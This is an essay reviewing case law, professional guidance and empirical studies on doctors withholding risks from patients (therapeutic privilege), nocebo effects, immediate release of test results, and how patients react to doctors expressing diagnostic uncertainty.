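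The D.C. Circuit was more careful in 1972. It accepted that hearing of a risk can make some patients so ill or distraught that they cannot decide rationally, become harder to treat, or suffer psychological damage. A doctor could withhold the risk if sound medical judgement showed that disclosure threatened the patient's well-being. But the reaction the doctor reasonably foresaw had to be "menacing", and the court wanted the privilege strictly limited because otherwise it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". The judges found no evidence that Canterbury's emotional makeup justified concealing the risk of paralysis from him.

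The Supreme Court of Canada set a looser rule. In *Hopp v Lepp* (1980), it said that a surgeon has "some leeway" in judging a patient's emotional condition, though this might only mean leeway to choose words kindly. In *Reibl v Hughes*, also in 1980, Chief Justice Laskin wrote that some patients might, for emotional reasons, be "unable to cope" with the facts about their treatment, and that the doctor may then be justified in withholding the information or making it more general. Laskin did not say how poorly the patient would have to cope, or how sure the doctor would have to be.

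A year later, the Ontario Court of Appeal loosened the rule further. In *Videto v Kennedy* it was summarising *Reibl*, but it listed the patient's "apprehension and reluctance to undergo the operation" among the possible grounds for saying less. Most people are apprehensive before an operation, so that ground could apply to most patients. And if reluctance counts, a doctor may stay silent because the patient might say no, which the D.C. Circuit had expressly refused to allow.

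Hadskis (2018), in *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, found ten later Canadian cases that mentioned therapeutic privilege in connection with consent to treatment. In seven, the court held that the privilege did not apply. In one, the judge denied that it existed in Canadian law, and in the other two it excused the doctor.

One of those two, *Puranen v Thomson* (1987), shows how much the looser wording can allow. A woman about to have a caesarean told the anaesthetist, Dr Thomson, that general anaesthetics did not "take" on her. He asked about her previous one and concluded that it had gone normally. There was a 10% chance that her epidural would fail and she would need a general anaesthetic, and if that happened, a 1 in 1,000 chance that she would feel pain during the operation. Thomson mentioned neither risk because she seemed anxious and he did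 not want to frighten her. The epidural failed, and she lay awake in excruciating pain, believing that she would die and unable to tell anybody.

The Manitoba court thought it would have been unwise to mention a general anaesthetic to a woman with her fears. But she had told Thomson exactly which risk worried her. On the particular-patient standard, that was a reason to discuss the risk with her, and perhaps to reassure her about how rare it was.

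In the other case, *Hajgato v London Health Association* (1982), the patient was having an elective operation for hip pain. Her doctors told her about the risk of infection but did not say that an infection could destroy the joint, which is what happened. The court allowed them to describe the risk in general terms because she was "nervous, apprehensive and frightened". Everything they told her was true, but she probably took "infection" to mean something that antibiotics would cure.

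Hadskis objects that both courts failed to separate two questions. A court should first ask whether a risk is material, and the patient's nervousness is irrelevant to that question. If it is, the court should then ask whether telling this patient about the risk would have harmed her. Neither court considered how likely or how serious that harm was.

Hadskis would keep the privilege but restrict it in four ways. The doctor must reasonably believe that disclosure carries a significant likelihood of a substantial and prolonged adverse effect, a threshold he takes largely from a Canadian decision on patients' access to their medical records. The doctor must first try all other reasonable options, such as giving the patient more time or bringing in a relative or a mental health professional. The chance that the patient will refuse treatment must not count as a reason to withhold information. And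 the privilege should never apply to elective procedures or to interventions that are not meant as treatment, such as some medical research. Hadskis accepts that perhaps no real case would ever meet all these conditions.

The UK Supreme Court kept the exception in *Montgomery*, although nothing in the case depended on it. A doctor may withhold a risk if he reasonably considers that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health". Lord Kerr and Lord Reed warned that doctors must not abuse the exception to prevent a patient from making an informed choice because she might choose something the doctor considers bad for her. McLellan's policy had that aim, since she kept quiet about shoulder dystocia to avoid requests for caesareans.

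The judges saw no need to define the exception further, so they left open who decides whether a doctor's fear of serious harm was reasonable. Cave points out that if this is a medical question, a doctor may only need to show that a responsible body of colleagues would have feared the same. The Bolam test, which the court had removed from the general rule on disclosure, would then apply again through the exception. In *Sidaway*, Lord Scarman said the doctor must prove the defence, but he also expected medical evidence to be of great importance.

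### Delay instead of silence

The AMA took a stricter position than any of these courts. Its opinion on informed consent had allowed doctors to withhold a risk if disclosure posed an "immediate and serious psychological threat" to the patient. In 2006 its ethics council proposed dropping that exception, and the AMA adopted a new policy under which withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is "ethically unacceptable". In *AMA*, a news report on the vote, O’Reilly (2006) summarised the new duty as disclosing all relevant information "sooner or later".

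Doctors could still consider delaying disclosure, but only if early communication was "clearly contraindicated", meaning there was a plain medical reason against it. They then had to monitor the patient, follow a definite plan so that the delay did not become permanent, and offer complete disclosure once the patient was able to decide whether to receive it. The council suggested consulting colleagues, the family or an ethics committee. It ruled out delaying merely to stop a patient refusing necessary treatment or to keep up hope.

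The AMA's current opinion keeps most of this. It makes an exception only for emergencies in which the patient cannot make an informed decision. Doctors may still spread information over time to suit the patient's preferences and ability to take it in, and they must still monitor the patient and have a definite plan. But the opinion no longer contains the line that permitted delay only when early communication was clearly contraindicated, so it is less clear how strong a reason a doctor needs to delay a conversation.

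A doctor can delay information without taking away the patient's choice only if the decision can wait too. If the surgeon in the earlier example operates on Wednesday and plans to discuss the risk of stroke on Friday, the patient loses her choice just as she would if he planned to say nothing. If no immediate decision depends on a distressing prognosis, waiting a few days to share it may do the patient very little harm.

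Under GMC guidance, a doctor who postpones information that a patient needs for a decision should tell her that there is more to discuss and arrange to discuss it as soon as is appropriate. The doctor must also record what is outstanding, why, and when the patient can hear it. The patient then knows that some information is missing, and she can ask for it or put off deciding. The AMA does not expressly require doctors to tell patients that there is more to discuss.

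The GMC, however, is the more permissive of the two on outright withholding. It says that in "very exceptional circumstances" it may be appropriate to withhold information that a doctor believes would cause the patient serious harm. Serious harm must mean more than the possibility that the patient will become upset or refuse treatment. A request from someone close to the patient, such as a son who asks the oncologist not to tell his mother, is not a good enough reason either.

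Professional ethics and the law can therefore differ on whether a doctor may withhold information. Cave notes that New York has made the privilege a statutory defence to claims of negligent non-disclosure, so a doctor there might win in court after doing what the AMA calls unacceptable.

### Does the information do harm?

The argument for the privilege is strongest when the doctor has a specific reason to expect that disclosure would cause grave harm. In *Nishi v Hartwell*, a Hawaiian case, a man with chest pains and high blood pressure was already very frightened when his doctors decided to look for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. They did not warn him that the procedure could paralyse him because they feared the warning would harm his health. A reaction to the drugs paralysed him, and the court accepted the doctors' reason for not warning him.

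In *Battersby v Tottman*, an Australian case from 1985, a doctor did not tell a severely ill psychiatric patient that the drug Mellaril could damage her eyesight. If she had known, she would probably have stopped taking it, and without it there was a significant risk that she would kill herself. The court also accepted this defence.

The fright itself could have harmed the man with high blood pressure, whereas Mrs Battersby was at risk from what she might decide once she knew. Under *Montgomery*, a British doctor cannot use the exception to control a capable patient's decision, however bad its likely results. To withhold the information from Mrs Battersby today, a doctor would have to show that her illness had taken away her capacity to decide.

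Good evidence of such harm is scarce. In 2006 the AMA's council wrote that "little is known" about how far alarming medical information ultimately harms patients. Hadskis cites studies in which telling patients about risks did not necessarily make them more anxious, and sometimes made them less so. Such studies mostly describe ordinary patients, whereas therapeutic privilege is for exceptional ones, so they cannot rule out harm to a particular person with a weak heart or suicidal thoughts. They are still a strong reason not to assume that a patient will be harmed by the information just because they are nervous.

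Doctors also find it hard to improve their predictions of harm, because a doctor who withholds information never finds out how the patient would have taken it. A doctor who has done this with twenty anxious patients may feel experienced without once having tested the belief that disclosure would harm them.

Withholding information can also cause physical harm. In *Pittman Estate v Bain*, a Canadian case from 1994, a hospital told a family doctor that his patient had received HIV-contaminated blood during heart surgery. The doctor did not tell the patient, partly because the patient was depressed. The patient later died of HIV-related pneumonia, and his wife had caught the virus from him. The court rejected the doctor's claim of therapeutic privilege because he had not done enough to establish that the patient was too unwell to hear bad news. A doctor weighing the harm of disclosure against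 the harm of silence also has to consider people other than the patient.

### Can silence protect autonomy?

A more interesting defence of the privilege appeals to autonomy itself. Informed consent is supposed to let people decide according to their own values. On this view, if a piece of information would leave a patient unable to reason at all, withholding it helps her make a decision that better reflects her values.

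Cave tests this with a patient who wants an operation but has a severe phobia of needles. If the doctor tells her she will need a catheter afterwards, she may panic and refuse surgery she would otherwise choose. Not mentioning the catheter would seem to help her get the operation she wants.

But Cave thinks this gives doctors too much discretion, because they can easily mistake a decision they find irrational for an inability to decide. A patient may hate catheters so much that she prefers to live with her illness. Her doctor may think this foolish, but the law lets a capable adult refuse treatment for a bad reason or no reason.

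Cave concludes that England and Wales can do without the exception. It could help where disclosure depends entirely on what a hypothetical reasonable patient would want, because it would let the doctor consider the actual patient. Since *Montgomery*, however, English law has taken account of the particular patient and allowed her to decline information. The exception could also help if the law had no other way to protect people who cannot decide for themselves, but in England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does this. If an impairment of the mind or brain leaves someone unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision, others decide in her best interests and involve her as far as possible. In an emergency, the separate doctrine of necessity can justify treatment.

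This settles most of the cases, but two parts of the argument are weaker than the rest. Cave discusses a very elderly man who needs an operation that carries a risk of impotence. If his doctor knows that impotence is unlikely to trouble him but that hearing about it would frighten him, Cave thinks the materiality test itself leaves some scope to limit what the doctor says. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of the test, which counts a risk as material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, even if the patient himself would not. The doctor could, however, ask the man whether he wants to hear about effects on his sex life. If he says no, he has waived the information, and the doctor does not need an exception to withhold it.

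The other difficulty is timing. Under the Act's official code of practice, clinicians should not assess people's understanding before giving them the information. But in the needle-phobia case, the information itself would remove the patient's capacity. A doctor who withholds it is predicting that she would lose capacity, much as a doctor claiming therapeutic privilege predicts harm. Cave replies that consent develops over a conversation, so signs that a patient cannot process one fact may justify withholding the next. Capacity is also assessed separately for each decision, and disputes can go to the Court of Protection, which specialises in such questions.

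Those safeguards require more than a doctor's private judgement that the patient could not cope, but the proposal still relies on some of the same guesswork under a different name. It also leaves out patients like the frightened man in *Nishi*, who had weak blood vessels but could presumably reason well enough. Cave accepts this because an exception for everyone whom stress might injure would cover many patients with heart disease or depression. A doctor would therefore have to tell a patient like the man in *Nishi* about the risk, and find a gentle way to do it.

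### Trust, and who seems too fragile

A capable patient who discovers that her doctor hid something may reasonably doubt the next thing he tells her. The AMA's council feared that well-meant deception would weaken trust in the profession as well as in the individual doctor. It offered little direct evidence of this, but its reasoning doesn't depend on patients discovering deception often. If patients know that doctors may hide alarming facts from people who seem fragile, "there is nothing to worry about" becomes less reassuring to an anxious patient, who can't tell whether it's true even when nothing is seriously wrong.

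The privilege also requires doctors to judge who is fragile. In *Unjust silence*, Kropf (2026) argues that most debate about the practice concerns autonomy and harm, and overlooks justice. Kropf uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which describes wrongs done to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. Hermeneutical injustice, in Kropf's use, occurs when people are shut out of shared knowledge and so cannot understand or contribute.

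Age is the clearest example. A doctor may assume that an old man can no longer reason well, or that he has little use for a full account because he has few years left. If the man says he wants to know everything and the doctor discounts this because of his age, the doctor wrongs him by giving too little weight to what he knows about his own life. Saying less to old people also saves time, so a busy doctor may find the assumption convenient.

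Kropf sees a similar unfairness in the doctor-patient relationship. Whether a doctor thinks a patient could bear the truth depends on how well the doctor knows and likes that patient. So two equally resilient patients with the same illness may learn different amounts about it because one has had the same doctor for fifteen years.

Kropf's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often doctors withhold information from older patients or from strangers. It also stretches the term "hermeneutical", which Fricker applied to people who lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience, such as a woman harassed at work before anyone had a name for it. A patient whose doctor conceals a prognosis lacks a fact that she would understand if told. The point about testimony is stronger, because the patient usually has the best evidence about what she can bear, and a doctor relying on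 the privilege normally decides without asking her.

Kropf does not conclude that withholding is always wrong, and suggests that family caregivers might take part in decisions about it, since they often know the patient's fears better than any doctor. That may be true, but relatives can be overprotective and have interests of their own. It is sensible for a doctor to ask a daughter how her father copes with bad news, but letting her decide whether he hears it would do him the same injustice as letting the doctor decide.

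### When the warning causes the symptom

The nocebo effect, in which expecting harm helps to cause it, is a difficulty for all the arguments so far. Someone who reads that a tablet may cause nausea may feel sick just from reading it. In the legal cases, the danger arose because the patient was unusual, and a doctor could doubt whether it was real. But a nocebo effect can happen to robust people, and the doctor may cause it by disclosing what informed consent requires.

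*The Nocebo Effect*, a review of the research, describes an early study by Daniels and Sallie of patients having a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine. They told 15 patients to expect a headache afterwards, and seven of them had one. None of the 13 patients who were not warned had one. The study was very small, but the result is hard to explain by chance. If the seven headaches had occurred at random among the 28 patients, all seven would have been in the warned group about once in 184 times.

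Later studies are less consistent. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a systematic review of experiments, includes five on side effects. Men with an enlarged prostate reported reduced semen volume more often if researchers had told them about possible sexual side effects. Among people having acupuncture for chronic back pain, stronger warnings made no significant difference. In another experiment, about a quarter of participants blamed their symptoms on a medicine that did not exist, and those who did were much more likely to say they would stop taking it.

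Holzhüter and Hamann (2020), in *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making*, randomly assigned 51 psychiatric inpatients with depression and sleep problems to receive either thorough information about adverse effects or a simple consent procedure. All of them then knowingly took a placebo in place of their sleeping medicine. The groups did not differ significantly in how impaired the pill made them feel. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and people who know a pill is inert may have less reason to fear it.

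In the systematic review, the warnings mainly affected what people reported or blamed on the treatment, and the experiments did not generally produce physical deterioration. These effects can still harm patients. A headache hurts whatever its origin, and a patient who stops a useful drug because of nausea loses its benefit. There is also some evidence that expectation can change the body directly. *The Nocebo Effect* cites an experiment in which asthma patients received a drug that normally widens the airways, and their airways narrowed when researchers told them it would have that effect.

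Therapeutic privilege is poorly suited to preventing nocebo effects. Most nocebo symptoms are too mild to count as serious harm, so neither *Montgomery* nor the GMC's rule would allow doctors to withhold warnings to prevent them. The privilege also requires a judgement about the individual patient, whereas almost any patient might be susceptible to almost any warning. If that possibility were enough to justify withholding information, doctors could stop mentioning side effects altogether.

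Canadian radiologists once came close to that position over a much graver risk. Hadskis describes *Meyer Estate v Rogers* (1991), in which a patient died of an allergic reaction to a dye injected for a scan. The radiologist had deliberately not mentioned the risk of death, which was between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 100,000. The national association of radiologists advised its members not to mention it because anxiety might make a reaction more likely. Even if that was correct, the policy kept the risk from every patient, including those who would have taken the news calmly. The judge held that Canadian law contained no therapeutic privilege.

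Some researchers propose a narrower solution called contextualised informed consent, in which doctors adapt side-effect information to the drug and the patient. A doctor might describe every serious risk in full but not list vague complaints, such as tiredness, that patients can easily develop just from hearing about them. One objection is that a minor side effect may affect a particular patient's decision. Tiredness matters to a lorry driver, for example, and the doctor will not know the patient's job without asking.

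Patients who knew about the nocebo effect could decide for themselves how much to hear about side effects. *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients' Need for Information About Antidepressants* describes an online experiment with 97 people who had recently started antidepressants. Half read a page about the nocebo effect and the others read about the history of the drugs. Those who read about the nocebo effect were less interested in full information about side effects and more often agreed that withholding some of it could be useful. Only three of them had heard of the effect before. The experiment measured preferences and did not test whether people who chose to hear less went on to feel better. Even so, a patient who knows why she might want a shorter list and chooses one has waived the rest, while a doctor who shortens it without telling her makes that choice for her.

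Doctors can also make a warning less alarming without leaving anything out. "Nine in ten people don't get this headache" gives the same figure as "one in ten people do". If a drug has been tested against a placebo, doctors can compare the side effects of the two. When 12% of people on the drug felt sick and so did 9% of people on the placebo, a doctor who mentions only the 12% makes the drug sound worse than it is. Giving both numbers tells the patient more and probably frightens her less. Neither method helps much with the lumbar puncture, where "you may get a headache" is already short and true, and the doctor may have to accept that an honest warning will give some patients a headache.

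### When patients see the results first

In the United States, federal rules have taken some of these decisions about timing away from doctors. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act that took effect in April 2021 generally barred doctors and hospitals from withholding patients' electronic health information. Many hospitals responded by releasing test results to patients' online accounts as soon as they were ready, so a patient could read her biopsy report before her oncologist did.

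The rules included a narrow exception for preventing harm. A clinician could withhold a patient's own result only if the clinician reasonably believed that doing so would substantially reduce a danger to the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else. Emotional distress was not enough. This is stricter than *Montgomery*, which allows for serious detriment to health, and much stricter than the "unable to cope" standard.

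Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal*, surveyed people who had looked up test results at four American academic medical centres. Of 8,139 respondents, 96% wanted to keep receiving results immediately, even if their clinician had not yet reviewed them. The figure was almost as high among those with abnormal results. About 7.5% of respondents said that seeing their results before hearing from a clinician had made them more worried. This was true of about 16.5% of those with abnormal results and 5% of those with normal ones.

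Fewer than one in five of those invited replied, and all who did had chosen to open their results online. Patients who dread such news may never have logged in. The survey measured worry, so it could not detect the rare, severe harm that therapeutic privilege is meant to prevent. But if doctors were right that ordinary patients need protection from unwelcome facts, far more than one in six patients with abnormal results should have come away more worried, and many of them should have wanted the old delay back.

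The percentages only partly reflect a drawback of immediate release. The AMA lets doctors pace bad news to suit the patient, but they cannot do that if the patient sees the laboratory's report first. A woman who opens a pathology report alone on a Friday evening may spend the weekend worrying about a word she does not understand. Her doctor can prevent some of this when ordering the biopsy, by explaining what the report might show and asking whether she would rather read it immediately or wait to go through it together.

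## Do patients want to hear about uncertainty, and how does it affect them?

Doctors disagree about whether admitting doubt upsets patients. Some don't tell patients that a diagnosis is uncertain, to spare them worry. Others do tell them, for the same reason, because a patient who already suspects cancer may feel better once the doctor has discussed it. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, researchers asked 36 hospital doctors to explain invented cases to an interviewer as they would to a typical patient. What the doctors said varied a good deal, and some did not mention doubts they had. Both groups rely on beliefs about how patients react, which researchers can test by asking patients.

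### How much patients want to know

*Information needs of patients with cancer* (Jenkins, Fallowfield and Saul, 2001) surveyed 2,331 patients who were waiting to see cancer doctors at 34 British hospitals. 87% wanted as much information as possible, good or bad, 5.4% wanted more only if the news was good, and 7.7% preferred to let the doctor decide what to tell them.

When the researchers asked about particular facts, 98% of patients wanted to know whether they had cancer, and 95% wanted to know their chances of cure. Among those who had said they would leave it up to the doctor how much to say, 87% wanted to know whether they had cancer and 73% wanted to know their chances of cure. A patient who leaves that decision to the doctor may therefore still expect to hear the main points.

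Most patients over 70 (81%) wanted as much information as possible, although they were about twice as likely as younger patients to leave disclosure to the doctor (13% against 6.5%). A doctor who told every older patient less would therefore give most of them less information than they want.

A review of 30 studies, *Information Needs Priorities in Patients Diagnosed With Cancer* (Tariman, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2014), also found that cancer patients gave the highest priority to information about prognosis, diagnosis and treatment options.

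A chance of cure already expresses uncertainty, but Jenkins and colleagues did not ask patients whether they wanted to hear that a figure was unreliable or that the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis. A patient might want all the known facts and still dislike hearing how much is unknown.

### Choosing between two doctors

In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) put this question to 111 members of the UK public, none of them doctors or medical students. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two cases, a headache or a change in bowel habit, and showed them two videos of a doctor explaining the diagnosis to the camera. In one video the doctor expressed uncertainty in several ways, and in the other he acknowledged none. The researchers kept the rest of the consultation the same and randomised the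 order of the videos.

Participants rated their worry, trust and other reactions from 0 to 10 after each video, and at the end said which video they preferred. Seventy-one chose the one with more uncertainty. From this the researchers estimated that 64% of people would prefer it (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%).

The same video also made people more worried, by an average of 1.14 points. It did not significantly change their trust in the doctor, their satisfaction or their view of his competence. All three averages rose slightly, and the results largely rule out an average fall in trust of more than about 0.3 points. The results therefore support doctors who expect hearing about uncertainty to worry patients more, at least on average, but not those who expect it to reduce trust.

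Cox and colleagues also looked for characteristics that would predict who wanted to hear more. They found no detectable difference between people who had experienced the symptoms themselves and those who had not. People with high scores on a 12-item scale of intolerance of uncertainty, which measures how badly someone reacts to not knowing, did not differ detectably from the rest either. This may be because a person who hates not knowing might want the doctor either to say nothing about doubt or to explain every detail of it.

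Education did not predict preference either, but the study could not test this well. About three-quarters of the participants had a degree, and of the 26 who did not, only seven had left education by the age of 16. With so few non-graduates, the study could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points between them and graduates. The finding gives doctors no reason to tell less educated patients less, but it is only weak evidence that education makes no difference.

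The participants were also not ill, and they could not ask the doctor anything. Real patients have more to fear, but those alarmed by the word "cancer" could ask how likely it was, and might then worry less than these viewers did.

The doctor in the more uncertain video also gave more detail, because he expressed his doubts by naming possible diagnoses and explaining what the tests could and could not exclude. One participant contrasted this with the other video, in which he referred only to "sinister illnesses". The most common reason people gave for preferring the more uncertain video was that they wanted to be better informed, so some may have liked the extra detail rather than the admission of doubt. Doctors can't completely separate the two in practice, because a doctor who admits that a scan might have missed something usually has to say what it might have missed.

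### Opposite reactions to the same words

Participants often gave opposite reasons for their choices. Some found the uncertain doctor frightening. He had said cancer was unlikely, and one viewer was nervous because he had not ruled it out. Another complained that he kept switching between saying there was nothing to worry about and saying there might be.

Others found the same doctor reassuring. They would have thought of cancer anyway, or looked up their symptoms at home, and they wanted to know that he had considered it. The confident doctor worried them because they could not tell what he had checked.

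A third group wanted to be told even though it worried them. One participant said the fuller account made them more worried but added, "I would always rather know the full truth". Cox and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patients with endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, often considered hearing about uncertainty the lesser of two evils.

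People were just as divided about the doctor. One thought that words like "likely" and "unlikely" made him sound more honest. Another took his offer of a further test if the patient came back as a sign that he lacked confidence. Some people's trust may therefore have risen, and others' fallen, by more than the small average change.

Participants also differed on what they would do next. Some said they would be more likely to return if their symptoms got worse, because they knew the diagnosis was uncertain. One feared that they would insist on tests that were probably unnecessary. On average, neither the wish for further tests nor the stated likelihood of returning changed significantly. Most participants already said they would very probably return, which left little room for an increase. Saying so also takes no effort, whereas a real patient who returns may have to take a day off work or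 wait for hours in an emergency department.

Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should err on the side of disclosing more when they don't know how much a patient wants to hear. They doubt that doctors can rely on patients to say what they want, and they argue that disclosure suits the majority. A 64% majority is not a very strong reason on its own, since more than a third of patients would get an explanation they like less. A better reason is that patients can stop a doctor who is telling them too much, but may not know what to ask if they hear too little, a point made in *Montgomery*.

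### Differences between cultures

Jenkins and colleagues invited 2,681 patients to take part in their survey. Poor English and worried relatives were two of the most common reasons for declining. The survey may therefore have missed many patients whose families would rather the doctor did not tell the patient everything.

In some cultures, families expect to control this information. *End-of-life issues in the acute and critically ill patient* describes the family as responsible for medical decisions in Hispanic and Korean cultures, though it warns against assuming that every member of a culture shares its customs. A family can also be responsible for decisions without being the only ones told. Jenkins and colleagues noted that some older patients want the doctor to decide about treatment but still want to know the reasons, and a patient could feel the same way about her family deciding.

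*Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism* describes Mrs Y, a sixty-year-old Japanese American woman who went to an American emergency room with a fever and bruises. The doctors diagnosed leukaemia. Her family insisted that they had the right to keep the diagnosis from her, but the doctors told her because they thought she had to be able to make her own decisions. In the article's account, the family and the doctors each had a firm view of what was good for Mrs Y, but nobody seems to have asked her how much she wanted to know.

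The same article cites interviews with Indian, Filipino, Chinese and Italian families, some of whom called the Western way of telling people about a terminal illness "too abrupt", "terrifying" and "blunt". These complaints are partly about manner, and a doctor could address them by going more slowly, choosing gentler words or having a relative in the room, without changing what the patient eventually learns. A family may instead object to any disclosure, but the GMC does not accept a relative's request as a good enough reason to withhold information.

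Surveys of doctors show differences too. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a survey that asked American and Japanese oncologists about telling children their diagnosis. Japanese doctors were more likely to leave disclosure to the family, but only 16.3% did so, compared with 6.9% of the Americans. The two groups differed much more about stigma. Among the Japanese doctors, 63.3% feared that the patient would be shunned and isolated if the community learned of the illness, compared with 6.6% of the Americans. A doctor can reduce that danger by keeping the diagnosis confidential.

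Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. *Assisted life termination and truth telling to terminally ill patients*, a survey of the Israeli public, asked whether doctors should tell patients the entire truth even when their condition was hopeless. 71% said yes, 19% said no and the rest were undecided. Answers did not differ significantly by ethnic group, sex or age, and high-school and university graduates answered similarly.

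Religion made more difference. Support for full disclosure was lowest among ultra-Orthodox Jews, at about 40%. Among Muslims and Druze, support was higher among those who described themselves as keeping tradition, at about 90%, than among secular or strictly religious people. A doctor who knew only that a patient was religious could therefore easily guess wrong, and one who assumed that an ultra-Orthodox patient opposed full disclosure would often be mistaken. The survey asked what doctors should do in general, and people might answer differently about their own illness.

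Sometimes the patient wants to protect the family. *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences of people*, a systematic review, includes telephone interviews with 24 Latina women who had metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). The women worried about burdening their relatives with the knowledge of how ill they were. A doctor who told the family first, out of respect for the culture, would have done what these women feared.

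Nearly all of this research is about grave diagnoses rather than uncertainty. A family that wants to hide a leukaemia diagnosis might welcome a doctor's uncertainty because it leaves room for hope, or might find it harder to bear than a definite answer.

### When doubt makes patients less satisfied

In an older American experiment, patients clearly preferred the confident doctor. Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, randomly assigned 304 patients in a clinic waiting room to watch one of five videotapes. In each, a woman with a heart murmur asked a doctor whether she needed antibiotics before dental work. The tapes lasted about seven minutes and differed only in one minute in the middle. The doctor prescribed the antibiotic in all five.

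Viewers rated their satisfaction with the doctor and how unsure they thought he was, both on scales from 1 to 7:

| What the doctor did before prescribing | Satisfaction | Perceived uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Left the room for a minute without saying why | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Admitted doubt and did not resolve it | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Admitted doubt and checked a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
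| Admitted doubt and checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Viewers were less satisfied when the doctor admitted doubt, but the differences were small. The choice of tape accounted for 7% of the variation in satisfaction. Age, income, race and education had no significant effect. About half of these patients had not been to college, so this is better evidence about education than the result from Cox and colleagues.

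Viewers' reactions also depended on how the doctor dealt with his doubt. When he checked a computer, they were not significantly less satisfied than when he expressed no doubt, but they liked him less when he looked the same thing up in a book. Viewers who believed that doctors should know the answer to every medical question reacted especially badly to the book and rather well to the computer. The study took place in 1986, when viewers may have seen a computer as advanced technology and a textbook as a sign that the doctor had forgotten his training. Patients today might react differently to both.

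Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, randomly assigned American parents to one of three accounts of a consultation about a child. The doctor either said they were not sure of the diagnosis, listed several diseases it could be, or named the most likely one. According to The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure*, parents given the first account thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions.

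The experiment compared three ways of expressing doubt, and "I'm not sure" did worst. It doesn't show that uncertainty itself damages trust, because none of the parents met a doctor who claimed to be sure.

Real patients can react badly too. In *Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction*, Politi, Clark and colleagues (2011) observed 75 women at a breast clinic in Rhode Island who each faced a decision about surgery with no clearly best option. For instance, a woman with several small tumours in one part of her breast might have to choose between removing that part and removing the whole breast. The researchers scored how fully the surgeon explained the uncertainty. One to two weeks later, before any operation, they asked the women how satisfied they were with their decision.

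Among the 46 women deciding about cancer treatment, those whose surgeons had explained more uncertainty were less satisfied, but this was not so among the 29 women deciding about prevention. When surgeons explained more uncertainty, women with more years of education were also less satisfied than those with fewer. This is evidence against the idea that doubt mainly troubles people with little schooling, though the sample is too small to settle the matter.

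Politi and colleagues could not randomly assign surgeons to express more or less doubt. Surgeons probably say more about uncertainty when the choice is especially hard, and a woman facing a hard choice may be less satisfied whatever her surgeon says. The researchers also compared the highly satisfied women with everyone else, and most ratings were towards the top of the scale, so the women counted as less satisfied were not necessarily unhappy.

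In ordinary general practice, the association can be the opposite. *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000) analysed recordings of 216 patients' visits to 43 American doctors. The doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of the visits, and did so more often with educated patients and those who asked more questions. Patients were more satisfied when their doctors expressed more uncertainty. But those doctors also gave more information, spoke more positively and treated patients more as partners. Once the researchers accounted for these habits, expressing uncertainty no longer predicted satisfaction.

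### Why the results conflict

Doctors in these studies were uncertain about different things. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the doctor did not know something he could find in a standard textbook. In Cox and colleagues' headache case, part of the doubt came from the test, because a CT scan can miss a bleed around the brain. The GMC asks doctors to tell patients which of these kinds of doubt they have. A patient may reasonably think less of a doctor for not having learned something, but not for the limits of a scanner.

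The women in Rhode Island also had more at stake than the people watching the headache video. They had to choose an operation knowing that the evidence did not show which was best, while the viewers only had to decide whether to go back if the pain got worse. Uncertainty may be easier to accept when it comes with a simple instruction than when it comes with a difficult choice.

Wording probably explains part of the conflict. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* (Medendorp, Stiggelbout and colleagues, 2021) describes another study in which patients lost confidence when doctors said "I don't know" but not when doctors asked a colleague or consulted a book. The doctor in the 1988 videotapes consulted a book only after admitting he was unsure, which may be why viewers disliked it. The doctor in Cox and colleagues' study mixed explicit admissions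 with words such as "likely", and people did not trust him less.

Listing the possible diseases may well be better than saying "I'm not sure", since it tells the patient more. But people may also like indirect wording because they don't notice the doubt, so their preference alone doesn't show that doctors should avoid saying "I'm not sure". In the 1988 experiment, satisfaction fell as perceived uncertainty rose, and perceived uncertainty explained about three times as much of the variation in satisfaction as the choice of tape did. If a parent hears "it's most likely a virus" and remembers only "it's a virus", the doctor has kept her trust by leaving her more confident than the evidence allows. The wording changes only the presentation if she still understands that the doctor could be wrong.

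What doctors do about uncertainty may matter as much as how they describe it. Medendorp and colleagues suggest that doubt lowers satisfaction mainly when doctors do nothing to help patients manage it, and they recommend a clear plan for follow-up. The 1988 results support this only partly. The doctor who looked up the answer in a book scored no better than the one who prescribed without resolving his doubt. The unresolved doubt stood out only after the researchers adjusted for how uncertain viewers thought the doctor was. Medendorp and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the advice they collected has little evidence behind it. Only 13 of the 47 publications they collected reported findings that directly supported their advice.

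Some evidence suggests that involving patients helps. In the Rhode Island clinic, discussing uncertainty lowered satisfaction less among cancer patients whose surgeons involved them more in the decision. *Dual attitudes toward doctors*, a recent randomised trial, found that people were more satisfied with shared decisions than with arbitrary ones. But the advantage was much smaller when treatment was frustrating, and the trial did not test how doctors should express doubt.

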